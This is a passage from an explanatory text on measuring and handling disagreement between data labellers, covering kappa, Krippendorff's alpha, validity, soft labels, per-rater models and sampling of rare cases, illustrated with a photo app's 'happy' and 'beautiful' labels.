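The low kappa partly reflects a real disagreement between Ana and Ben about which photographs are unhappy. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate agreement for each label separately. If both raters chose a label for $a$ items and only one of them chose it for $d$ items, the agreement on that label is $2a/(2a + d)$. In the mostly happy set, this gives $160/175 \approx 91\%$ for "happy" but $10/25 = 40\%$ for "not happy". In the mixed set, it is about 85% for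 both. The disagreement about unhappy photographs matters a lot if the app is supposed to keep sad pictures out of a slideshow.

In a study by Kowalska and colleagues, two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each eye should rule the dog out for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes were healthy enough. Agreement on the eyes that should rule a dog out was 22%. When the researchers recalculated kappa for hypothetical data with the same seven disagreements but about equal numbers of each verdict, it rose to 0.77.

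### Rare labels

Raw agreement is almost uninformative for rare labels. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark 10 of 1,000 photographs as "frightened" but have only 5 of those in common. They agree on 99% of the photographs, yet each marked only half of the photographs the other did. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49.

Kappa can also be 0 when raters agree on almost every item. In *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI answers, two people judged whether 30 statements had support in a source. One found support for all 30 and the other for 29. Kappa was 0 because a rater who always gives the same label will agree with anyone as often as chance predicts. If both raters give every item the same single label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

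Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, found that AC1 stayed close to raw agreement even for rare disorders. In some cases AC1 was 0.89 while kappa was 0. For Ana and Ben's mostly happy set, AC1 is about 0.81, so reporting it alone would hide their disagreement about "not happy". Publishing the full table of counts and the agreement on each label is safer. For a rare label, the company should also find extra photographs likely to show it, because a random sample of a hundred may contain none. It should report the kappa from the set with these added photographs separately, because kappas aren't comparable between sets with different proportions of each label.

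### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who have both labelled every item. Labelling projects often have dozens of raters who each see a small part of the data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains a more general measure, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. An item with only one label is excluded because it has no second label to compare. For two raters and a yes-or-no label, alpha is usually close to kappa. Alpha is 0.32 for the mostly happy set and 0.70 for the mixed one.

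Alpha can also count some disagreements more than others. For labels without an order, any mismatch counts as 1. For beauty scores, the company could use the squared difference, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large a difference in beauty as the step from 8 to 9. If that seems doubtful, the company could use a version of alpha that relies only on the order of the scores.

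One of Krippendorff's examples has four raters and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha is 0.74 if we treat the labels as unordered categories, 0.82 if we treat them as ranks and 0.85 if we treat them as evenly spaced numbers. It rises because most mismatches are between neighbouring values.

| Measure | Number of raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales | Corrects for chance |
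|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Yes, for items with at least two labels | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two (Fleiss's kappa extends it to more) | No | Only in a weighted version | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why 0.8 is only a convention

Researchers often compare these scores with fixed cut-offs. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* reproduces a scale from 1977. On that scale, Ana and Ben's agreement is "fair" for the mostly happy photographs and "substantial" for the mixed ones, although they disagree on 15 photographs in both cases.

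Another common rule is that a reliability of 0.8 is good and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces this rule to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when their reliability was below 0.8. Training a model is a different use of labels, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold to work.

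Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule with artificial data, for which they knew the right labels. They created 3,000 examples, added errors to the labels in 200 different ways and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples each time. When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them. Even at low kappas, it was more accurate on the right labels than on the faulty ones. But when simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same mistake, so the network looked more accurate than it was. If the features were only weakly related to the label, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

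A dataset with many careless clicks may therefore be better for training than one whose raters agree more but share a bad habit. The artificial data had only one feature and five labels, so the exact kappas won't apply to photographs.

Engineers can instead derive a threshold from the errors they can accept. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for people timing events in a video. They used 300 reference times to simulate 4,900 raters with different amounts of random and systematic error. This gave them the worst error to expect at each value of alpha. They then applied a threshold chosen this way to a group of trained human raters. All had an alpha above 0.9, but one still failed because of relatively large errors.

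### Finding the source of disagreement

A single score doesn't show why people disagree. The simplest next step is to have the same people label some of the photographs again, once they have had time to forget their answers. If Ana changes many of her labels, the photographs are unclear, she is careless, or her idea of happiness has shifted. If Ana and Ben both repeat their own labels but still disagree with each other, they probably mean different things by "happy".

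In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of texts on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but the correlation between raters was 0.69 for the form of the texts and 0.45 for their meaning. The raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of meaning, although scores can also look stable if raters use only part of the scale.

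Raters' scores sometimes converge when they label the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were. On the texts chosen for relabelling, correlations between raters were at most 0.24. When two of the raters scored these texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. Some of these texts were chosen because the raters had disagreed strongly, so some convergence was likely anyway. But the two raters may also have settled on a shared idea of subjectivity that neither had at the start.

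When raters label can matter too. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the raters had labelled within a minute of each other. For tweets with labels more than a day apart, kappa was 33 points lower. Later batches had longer gaps, so tiredness or harder tweets could have contributed to the difference. Raters working at the same moment may also have compared answers, in which case the 0.98 doesn't measure independent agreement.

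### Splitting the variance

For beauty scores, relabelling makes it possible to estimate the size of each part of the earlier formula, $y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + t_{ij} + e_{ij}$: the picture's appeal, the rater's generosity, private taste and chance. Suppose Ana and Ben give these scores:

| | Beach | Desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

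Of the 9 points Ana gave the beach, 6 are the overall average, 1 is there because the beach is the more popular picture, and 1 is there because Ana scores generously. The remaining point could come from Ana's love of beaches or a good mood that morning. If Ana gives the beach another 9 next month, love of beaches is the better explanation.

With many raters and photographs, the company can estimate the variance of each part. Half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same photograph gives the variance due to chance. The averages for each photograph and each rater then help to separate the rest. Suppose the results are 1.0 for the photographs, 0.5 for generosity, 1.0 for private taste and 0.5 for chance. Generosity doesn't affect correlations, because it raises or lowers all of a person's scores equally. The correlation between one person's first and second scores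 is then

$$\frac{1.0 + 1.0}{1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5} = 0.8,$$

while the correlation between two different people is $1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4$.

The company can remove differences in generosity by subtracting each rater's average from their scores, and it can reduce the effect of chance by collecting more scores. Variance from private taste may mean that the instructions are unclear, or that people like different things and the app should choose differently for different users.

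These figures also show why a published reliability score needs a description of what it measures. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion labels in 28 languages, distinguishes agreement between raters from the reliability of their combined label. The reliability of the combined label tends to rise with the number of raters. In the example above, two people's scores correlate at only 0.4, but the average scores of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.87. The panels would reliably reproduce the average taste even though many individuals don't share it.

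### Comparing groups and repeating the task

Raters may also disagree more with people outside their own group. To check, the company can compare how often pairs from the same group agree with how often mixed pairs do. If American raters agree with each other on 85% of photographs, Indonesian raters agree with each other on 84% and mixed pairs agree on 68%, the two groups are probably using different standards rather than rating carelessly.

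The same comparison can also trace disagreement to one rater. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters all agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, which included a new rater, the figure fell to 39%. The new rater marked 67% of the texts as stigmatising, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning raters, and agreed with each of them barely more often than expected by chance. These figures trace the disagreement to the new rater but don't establish who was right, because the experienced raters could have learned to overlook the same things.

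*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating the whole task at different times and with different pools of raters, then comparing both the combined labels and the agreement between pools. Changing one thing at a time helps show why the labels differ. If new raters from the same country give different labels, the procedure is unstable, but if only raters from another country do, the labels depend on who supplies them.

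Researchers once rebuilt part of ImageNet by following its documented procedure, including using pictures from the same period. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the new data still differed from the old, largely because of how the researchers combined several raters' answers into one label. Changing how many raters had to agree for a picture to be included produced very different datasets.

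Raters who choose the same label can still mean different things by it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked raters to judge whether one sentence followed from another and to explain their answers. In about 13% of cases, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Asking the app's raters to explain a few dozen of their labels could show whether two people who both clicked "happy" based it on a smile, a birthday cake or a wedding dress.

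### Why agreement is not validity

The methods described so far only compare labels with other labels of the same kind, so they would not detect a mistake that all the raters share, such as counting every polite smile as happiness.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a label that was probably very reliable but was a poor measure of patients' need for extra help. Some American healthcare programmes give this help to the patients who need it most, and choose them with models that predict the future cost of their care. Costs come from existing records, and two clerks would rarely disagree about them. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access. In one model that other researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly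 healthy.

Social scientists use several kinds of evidence to check for such problems. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend agreeing on the definition of an idea before designing the procedure for measuring it, so that disputes about the two can be kept separate. The app's users can debate whether the crying bride is happy, which is a dispute about the idea, without knowing statistics. Disputes about the procedure include whether raters apply the agreed definition correctly.

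Suppose the company defines "happy" as "the person was enjoying the moment". It can then check the label in four main ways.

**Content validity** is whether the label covers the construct. A happiness label based on smiles leaves out quiet contentment and includes polite smiles. The company also has to decide how to combine the labels for different faces in a photograph. If three people look happy and one looks miserable, a rule that requires only one happy face would put the picture in the slideshow.

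**Does it track other measures of the same thing?** To check this, called convergent validity, the company could ask people in a sample of photographs how they felt and compare their answers with the raters' labels. Memories are imperfect, but their errors differ from those of someone judging a face. Agreement with a commercial smile detector would be much weaker evidence, since the raters and the detector could both be treating smiles as happiness. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach warn that two programs that predict reoffending may agree because both count arrests as crimes.

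A label has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't depend on things it isn't meant to measure. It shouldn't depend on the brightness of the picture, for example, and people with the same expression shouldn't get different labels because of their gender, as they seem to in the datasets Chen and Joo studied. Some correlations are legitimate, however. If women in the albums really were enjoying themselves more often, a valid label would show that. Harvey and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers train a model to guess who produced an example. If the model succeeds, the data reflects individual raters as well as the intended construct.

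Labels have predictive validity if they predict the outcomes they should. To test this, the company needs an outcome that played no part in the labelling. For example, people might be more likely to choose photographs labelled "happy" when asked for reminders of a good day. A model's accuracy on held-out labels doesn't count, because it only shows that the model can reproduce the labels. The outcome also has to fit the label's definition. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which raters labelled people's emotions from moment to moment in videos, but the developers judged the labels by whether a model could predict if someone was generally sad.

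Jacobs and Wallach list three more checks. The first is whether the labels look plausible. The second is whether they agree with what is already known, such as that people enjoy parties more than hospital visits. For this check, the company would have to hide the background from the raters, who might otherwise label everyone at a party happy and make the check circular. The third is what happens when the labels are used. People with Parkinson's disease often have less mobile faces, so a family's slideshow of happy moments might leave them out.

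No score on these checks proves that a label is valid. Wallach and colleagues say that higher stakes require stronger evidence, and that a label checked for one use needs checking again for another. A "happy" label good enough for a slideshow might be unsuitable for monitoring patients.

### What people do in practice

Few projects go this far. Most of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, but didn't document or publish the results. Many aimed for high agreement because they felt others would not accept their labels without it, even though they knew it didn't prove the labels correct. It is especially rare for the same person to label the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting it. Comparing datasets is also difficult, since in one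 review of datasets on how languages express negation, a third had no labelling guidelines.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that the field commonly treats disagreement as noise, and that agreement scores and majority votes push minority views out of the data. They add that agreement can be misleading, because raters who risk losing pay may suppress their own judgement and give matching labels based on a shared guess about what the client wants.

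Munir and colleagues argue that a high kappa or alpha requires removing raters or labels that diverge. That isn't generally true, because raters can also agree when a task is easy and clear. The practice is dangerous when a company discards raters until the score is high enough. The review covers only published research that discusses labelling choices, so it can't show how common these practices are inside companies.

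### When the rater is a language model

Companies increasingly use language models to label data. Two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that models made fewer mistakes than humans, though the mistakes were harder to explain. Models don't get tired, and the same model with the same instructions will often repeat its answer. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of models working alongside human raters, gives the usual interpretation of high agreement, that the instructions are clear and the data is straightforward. But when all the raters are copies of one model, that may be the only reason they agree.

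In the formula for beauty scores, a model may have little random variation ($e$), but its generosity ($b$) and its particular likings ($t$) are the same in every copy, so averaging a hundred copies won't remove them. Small changes to the instructions can matter more. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which minor rewording led to dramatically different labels, so the company should test several wordings, not just repeat one.

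Comparing the model with people is more informative, but the result depends on which people are chosen. For *ragR*, two people first labelled the same items and agreed on at least 95% of them, giving a consistent standard for testing an automatic rater. A match with that standard would show that the software judges as those two people do, which may be enough for a factual question but would be little evidence of what the app's users find beautiful.

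Munir and colleagues report that models acting as judges tend to reflect the views of managers and decision-makers more than those of the people affected. For instance, models underestimated the hostility that disabled people recognised in remarks about disability. If few of the human raters belong to the affected group, average agreement can be high despite this gap, so the company should compare the model with each group separately.

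People who check a model's labels may simply accept them. Munir and colleagues found repeated evidence that reviewers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, and Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which people adopted a model's labels even though they would have chosen differently on their own. If the photo app's reviewers see "happy" before they look at the face, their agreement with the model will be too high. To measure agreement fairly, the company has to collect the reviewers' labels before showing them the model's.

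The validity checks also apply to models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to examine language models as judges of text. A model that labels smiles as happiness would fail the comparison with people's own reports, just as a human rater who did the same would.

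## What to do when raters disagree

Suppose ten raters label the photo app's picture of the crying bride, and six choose "happy" while four choose "not happy". The right response depends on whether the company wants the label to follow one fixed meaning of "happy" or to record the range of meanings people have.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. In prescriptive labelling, the company writes one definition of each label, and raters apply it even if they disagree. The 6–4 split then means that some raters misapplied the instructions or that the instructions don't cover crying brides. In descriptive labelling, the company asks raters for their own views. The split then shows that about 60% of these people see the bride as happy.

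Nobody gave the app's raters a definition of "happy" or asked for their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues warn that data collected this way has no clear use, because the labels don't have one consistent meaning and don't measure the range of raters' views in a way anyone can interpret.

For the slideshow, a prescriptive "happy" label makes sense because the company needs the feature to behave predictably and can write a rule such as "smiling or laughing, with or without tears". Users who dislike the rule can read it and object. A descriptive "happy" label would suit, for example, a feature that predicts whether relatives will find a picture cheerful.

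The descriptive approach usually suits "beautiful", because the company wants to know what its users like and has no better authority than them. The choice of raters then matters a great deal, as Jetpac found when it asked which places people wanted to visit. The company could write rules for sharp focus and level horizons, but it should call the resulting label "technical quality".

### Rewriting the instructions

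Under the prescriptive approach, the company collects the photographs that raters disagree about and asks the raters for their reasons. It then decides on a rule, adds it to the instructions with examples, and has raters relabel the affected photographs. If the new rule says that tears of joy count as happy, most of the ten raters should now choose "happy" for the bride.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

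| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement, so a sentence about what "happy" means may not help the photo company much. But detailed guidelines are expensive, because their writers have to know the subject and the data, and raters need training. They will still miss some cases. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long in 2021.

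Rewriting assumes that the company is entitled to settle the question, and it loses the opinions of the four people who said "not happy".

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine the labels is to keep the most common one. The bride then gets the label "happy", as she would if all ten raters had chosen it.

Taking the majority label is reasonable if the photograph has one right answer and the raters are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Suppose six raters label a photograph "happy" and four label it "unhappy." Each rater is right 80% of the time, and happy and unhappy photographs are equally common. Four votes on each side cancel out, and the two remaining "happy" votes give odds of $(0.8/0.2)^2 = 16$ to 1 that "happy" is right.

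Under the same assumptions, though, only about 9% of photographs would split 6–4 in either direction. If a third of the app's photographs split that way, the raters are less accurate than the company thinks, the photographs are harder to judge than it thinks, or people mean different things by "happy". If the company keeps only the majority label, it loses the vote counts that would reveal this.

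### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for medical records in which nobody knows the true answer. It estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, sets out the procedure:

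1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the raters' votes.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds is over.

Each rater has a separate error rate for each true label. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_j(v \mid k)$ is the chance that rater $j$ answers $v$ when the truth is $k$, then

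$$P(k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(v_j \mid k).$$

Suppose the six people who chose "happy" for the bride are lenient. They say "happy" for 90% of happy photographs but also for 60% of unhappy ones. The other four are stricter, and say "not happy" for 90% of unhappy photographs and 30% of happy ones. If both labels are equally common, the odds that the bride is happy are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^6 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 0.14,$$

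which is a probability of about 12%. The four strict raters outvote the six lenient ones, because a "happy" from someone who says it so often is weak evidence.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority vote when raters have different patterns of error. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) gives an example in which five dentists checked X-rays of 3,689 teeth for decay. The model estimated that four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but worse at spotting decay, while the fifth was better at spotting decay. For 789 of the teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay.

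*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method requires raters to behave consistently and their errors to be independent once the true label is known. These are strong assumptions, and the crying bride probably breaks the second because she is confusing for everyone. An extension called GLAD partly addresses this by estimating each item's difficulty. Pullin and colleagues warn that the standard way of fitting the model gives overconfident results, sometimes with estimated error rates of exactly 0 or 1. They recommend a Bayesian version that keeps more of the uncertainty.

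Whether a tooth is decayed doesn't depend on what the dentists say, but the bride may have no true label independent of the raters. If most raters count polite smiles as happy and a few consistently don't, the model will treat the few as inaccurate and give their votes little weight, even though they only mean something different by "happy".

### Training on the full spread of labels

Instead of choosing one label, the company can train the model on the vote shares, 0.6 for "happy" and 0.4 for "not happy". These are called soft labels. If $p$ is the model's probability for "happy", the usual loss for this photograph is

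$$L(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With the majority label the loss would be $-\log p$, and training would push $p$ towards 1. The model would learn to be certain about a photograph that divided the raters.

Soft labels depend on having enough raters who resemble the people whose views matter. Even if the ten raters were a random sample of users, a 60% share among them would be compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% among all users. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative spread for each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, which few projects can afford. One study they cite had 641 raters but only 15 texts.

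Vote shares also don't show why raters disagree. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines labels that three people gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One rater named an emotion in only 184 passages and left most of the others blank. A blank is different from a decision that a passage has no emotion, but a careless analysis would count both as disagreement. In other cases, raters chose different labels because a passage plausibly expressed two emotions at once. Similarly, a 6–4 split could come from ten unsure raters or from two groups who are each certain.

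### One output per rater

A company that wants to keep track of who gave which label can train a model with a separate output for each rater. The outputs share most of the model, but each is trained on one rater's labels. For the bride, the model would ideally predict "happy" for the six raters who chose that label and "not happy" for the other four.

A model with a separate output for each rater needs many labels from each one, and raters who are consistent over time. The company can average the outputs to estimate the vote share, or give some raters more weight than others. But the model has no output for an app user who has never labelled anything, so it can't predict that person's view directly.

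### Weighting raters to match the users

If the raters differ from the app's users, the company can weight their labels as it would reweight training examples. Suppose eight of the ten raters are under 40, but half of the users are over 40. Each younger rater gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each older rater a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If all six "happy" votes came from younger raters, the weighted share for "happy" is $6 \times 0.625 / 10 = 37.5\%$, so "happy" loses its majority. This result is fragile because only two raters represent half of the users.

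Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested a version of this that copies the labels of under-represented raters (*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, 2025). They simulated labels for 3,000 tweets from two equally common kinds of people, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. A model trained on an unbalanced group of raters gave probabilities further from the true vote shares than a model trained on a balanced group did. Copying labels made its probabilities about as good as the balanced model's.

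Its accuracy on yes-or-no answers hardly changed, because a shift in the vote share often leaves the majority the same. For hate speech, which was rarer, the copying didn't help overall, though there were signs of improvement on the most disputed tweets. The simulation also guaranteed that group membership explained the labels. With real raters, weighting by age would have no effect if age had no relation to what people call happy.

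### Asking which face is the odd one out

Another option is to have raters compare faces without using the word "happy". In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed people three faces at a time and asked which was least like the other two. They collected 638,180 judgements of 4,921 faces from 1,645 raters. They then trained a model to place each face on a set of numerical scales, so that similar faces had similar values, and to estimate how much each rater relied on each scale.

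The model ended up with 22 scales. When the researchers asked other people to describe them, the descriptions included age, gender, face shape and facial hair. Two scales matched smiling and neutral expressions, which showed that some raters had considered expression even though the instructions told them to ignore it.

The raters differed in ways that helped the model predict their choices. On new faces, it predicted 61.7% of choices correctly when given each rater's identity, but 52.8% when Andrews and colleagues randomly swapped the identities. Random guessing would give 33%.

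The company could show raters the bride beside a laughing guest and a sobbing mourner. Their choices would place her somewhere between the two without anyone having to define happiness. But someone would still have to decide which scale measures happiness and how high a face must score to be included in the slideshow. The method also needs a great many judgements, since even 638,180 covered only 0.003% of the possible sets of three.

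### Three ways of training on disputed hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares majority vote, soft labels and per-rater outputs on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all the votes were for "hate speech" or "offensive", so the raters agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad it was.

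The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model. The per-rater version had an output for each of the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts, and it averaged those outputs to get its answer.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Per-rater outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
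| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts on the border of hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on border posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative recovered the accuracy lost on border posts. The small gain from soft labels could be due to chance, and the per-rater model did worse. But the per-rater model was much less confident when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues count this as better calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A company could use that lower confidence to send disputed posts to a person.

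Accuracy is a harsh test of the alternatives because it compares each answer with a single label per post. When two raters say "hateful" and one says "offensive", a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong. Soft labels are meant to predict how raters divide, which accuracy doesn't measure. Averaging the per-rater outputs also merges the views that the model had kept separate, as the researchers acknowledge. The results show that these methods didn't help BERT predict the majority label, but they don't show that the methods failed to represent minority views.

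HateXplain's raters also marked the words that justified their labels. This let Muhumuza and colleagues check whether people who disagreed on border posts had noticed different things. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters marked divided by the number either marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

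This suggests that many raters had different standards for when an offensive post counts as hateful. Misreading the posts wouldn't easily explain the pattern. Some raters may still have been careless, since someone in a hurry could spot an obvious slur and then click either label. The researchers say they can't separate different standards from noise with three raters per post.

### Predicting what each rater will say

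A 2025 competition scored models on how well they predicted disagreement between raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 15 teams that took part, working with four text datasets. One task was to predict the spread of labels for each text, and the other was to predict each rater's own label. The table gives errors on the second task for two of the best systems, Opt-ICL and twinhter, and for a baseline that always gives the most frequent label. Lower is better, and errors aren't comparable between rows because the datasets use different scales.

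| Dataset | Raters | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, was the only system that clearly beat the baseline on the irony dataset, and it still got 29% of individual labels wrong. Systems did far better on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything, but the best ones also used the raters' written explanations, which most products wouldn't have. The sarcasm dataset had even more raters than the irony one, yet Opt-ICL improved on the baseline there by a wider margin, which counts against Leonardelli and colleagues' suggestion that irony was hard because it had so many raters.

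Opt-ICL is a language model that reads examples of a rater's past labels before predicting a new one. Those examples improved its results a lot, while the rater's demographic details made almost no difference. The three best systems in the competition predicted individual labels first and then added them up to get the spread of labels, so modelling individual raters seems to help predict group labels too. But every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well such systems would predict the views of new users.

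### Is disagreement information or noise?

Some researchers argue that disagreement is information, and that majority vote silences minorities by discarding it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic texts, cites earlier work in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone couldn't explain it. Disagreement can also depend on raters' social groups. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which raters who weren't Black were more likely to call African American English toxic. If most raters aren't Black, majority vote makes their reaction the label treated as correct.

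*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that ordinary labelling may hide some disagreement. In its experiment, 104 people rated how harmful some deliberately ambiguous posts were, and 60 of them first talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. Agreement was lower in that group (an alpha of 0.066, compared with 0.111 for the others), but its members didn't work faster or write shorter explanations, as careless raters might. They also rated the posts as more harmful, which could partly be because the conversation hinted at what the researchers wanted.

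Others reply that much disagreement comes from carelessness. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates valid differences between raters from random ones caused by passing inattention or tiredness. Soft labels preserve both kinds. If one of the four people who said "not happy" had clicked the wrong button, the bride's true split would be 7–3, and the model would be trained on 0.6 instead of 0.7.

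*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the balance between rater error and real differences between raters as something to measure for each task. Its statistical model separates an item's difficulty, a rater's lasting tendencies and momentary lapses, and can also let the true label differ between raters. The researchers found signs of all these sources in one dataset of sentence pairs. Disagreement is therefore probably a mix of error and real difference, and a company has to find out how much of each it has, for instance by having people label the same photographs twice.

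Critics also point out that demographics predict individual labels poorly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 American raters, who had judged texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly, but giving it the rater's ID number helped much more. The demographic details mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique, so the model was probably using them to identify individual raters. Neither the details nor the ID number helped with raters the model had never seen.

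These results count against asking a model to imitate "a 45-year-old woman with a degree". They are weaker evidence against the claim about minorities, because groups can differ on average even when most of the variation is between individuals. Andrews and colleagues could tell which of two nationalities a rater belonged to from how the rater compared faces, with an AUC of roughly 0.87, but only for raters who had each made at least 200 judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention a study in which raters' demographics predicted their labels better than their individual identities did. A minority view may not belong to any demographic group, and then balancing the raters by age or race won't protect it.

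The app must either include the bride's photograph in the slideshow or leave it out, but the company can keep the spread of labels in training and make that decision afterwards. Suppose showing an unwelcome picture is three times as bad as leaving out a welcome one. The app should then include a photograph only if the probability $p$ that the user will see it as happy satisfies $p > 3(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.75$. At $p = 0.6$, the app would leave the bride's photograph out, although a majority vote would have included it. For a feature where wrongly including a picture matters less, the company could lower the threshold without collecting new labels.

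This works less well when one decision applies to everybody, as when a platform removes a post. Someone then has to draw one line between offensive and hateful posts. Detailed written instructions at least let the people affected see that choice and dispute it.

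## Why models fail on rare cases

Suppose the photo company could draw its million training photographs at random from an almost endless supply, and its raters agreed on every label. The data would still lack some kinds of photograph. If a kind makes up a share $p$ of the supply, the chance that none of $n$ random photographs shows it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If a case occurs once in a million photographs, a million photographs will contain one example on average ($np = 1$), and the chance that they contain none is $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$. The company would need about 3 million photographs for a 95% chance of getting at least one example, and 50 million to expect 50.

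Any one such case hardly matters, but there may be thousands of them. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the combined share of all the kinds missing from the data. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once, $N_1$, by the number of examples. If the million photographs include 20,000 kinds of scene that appear only once, then

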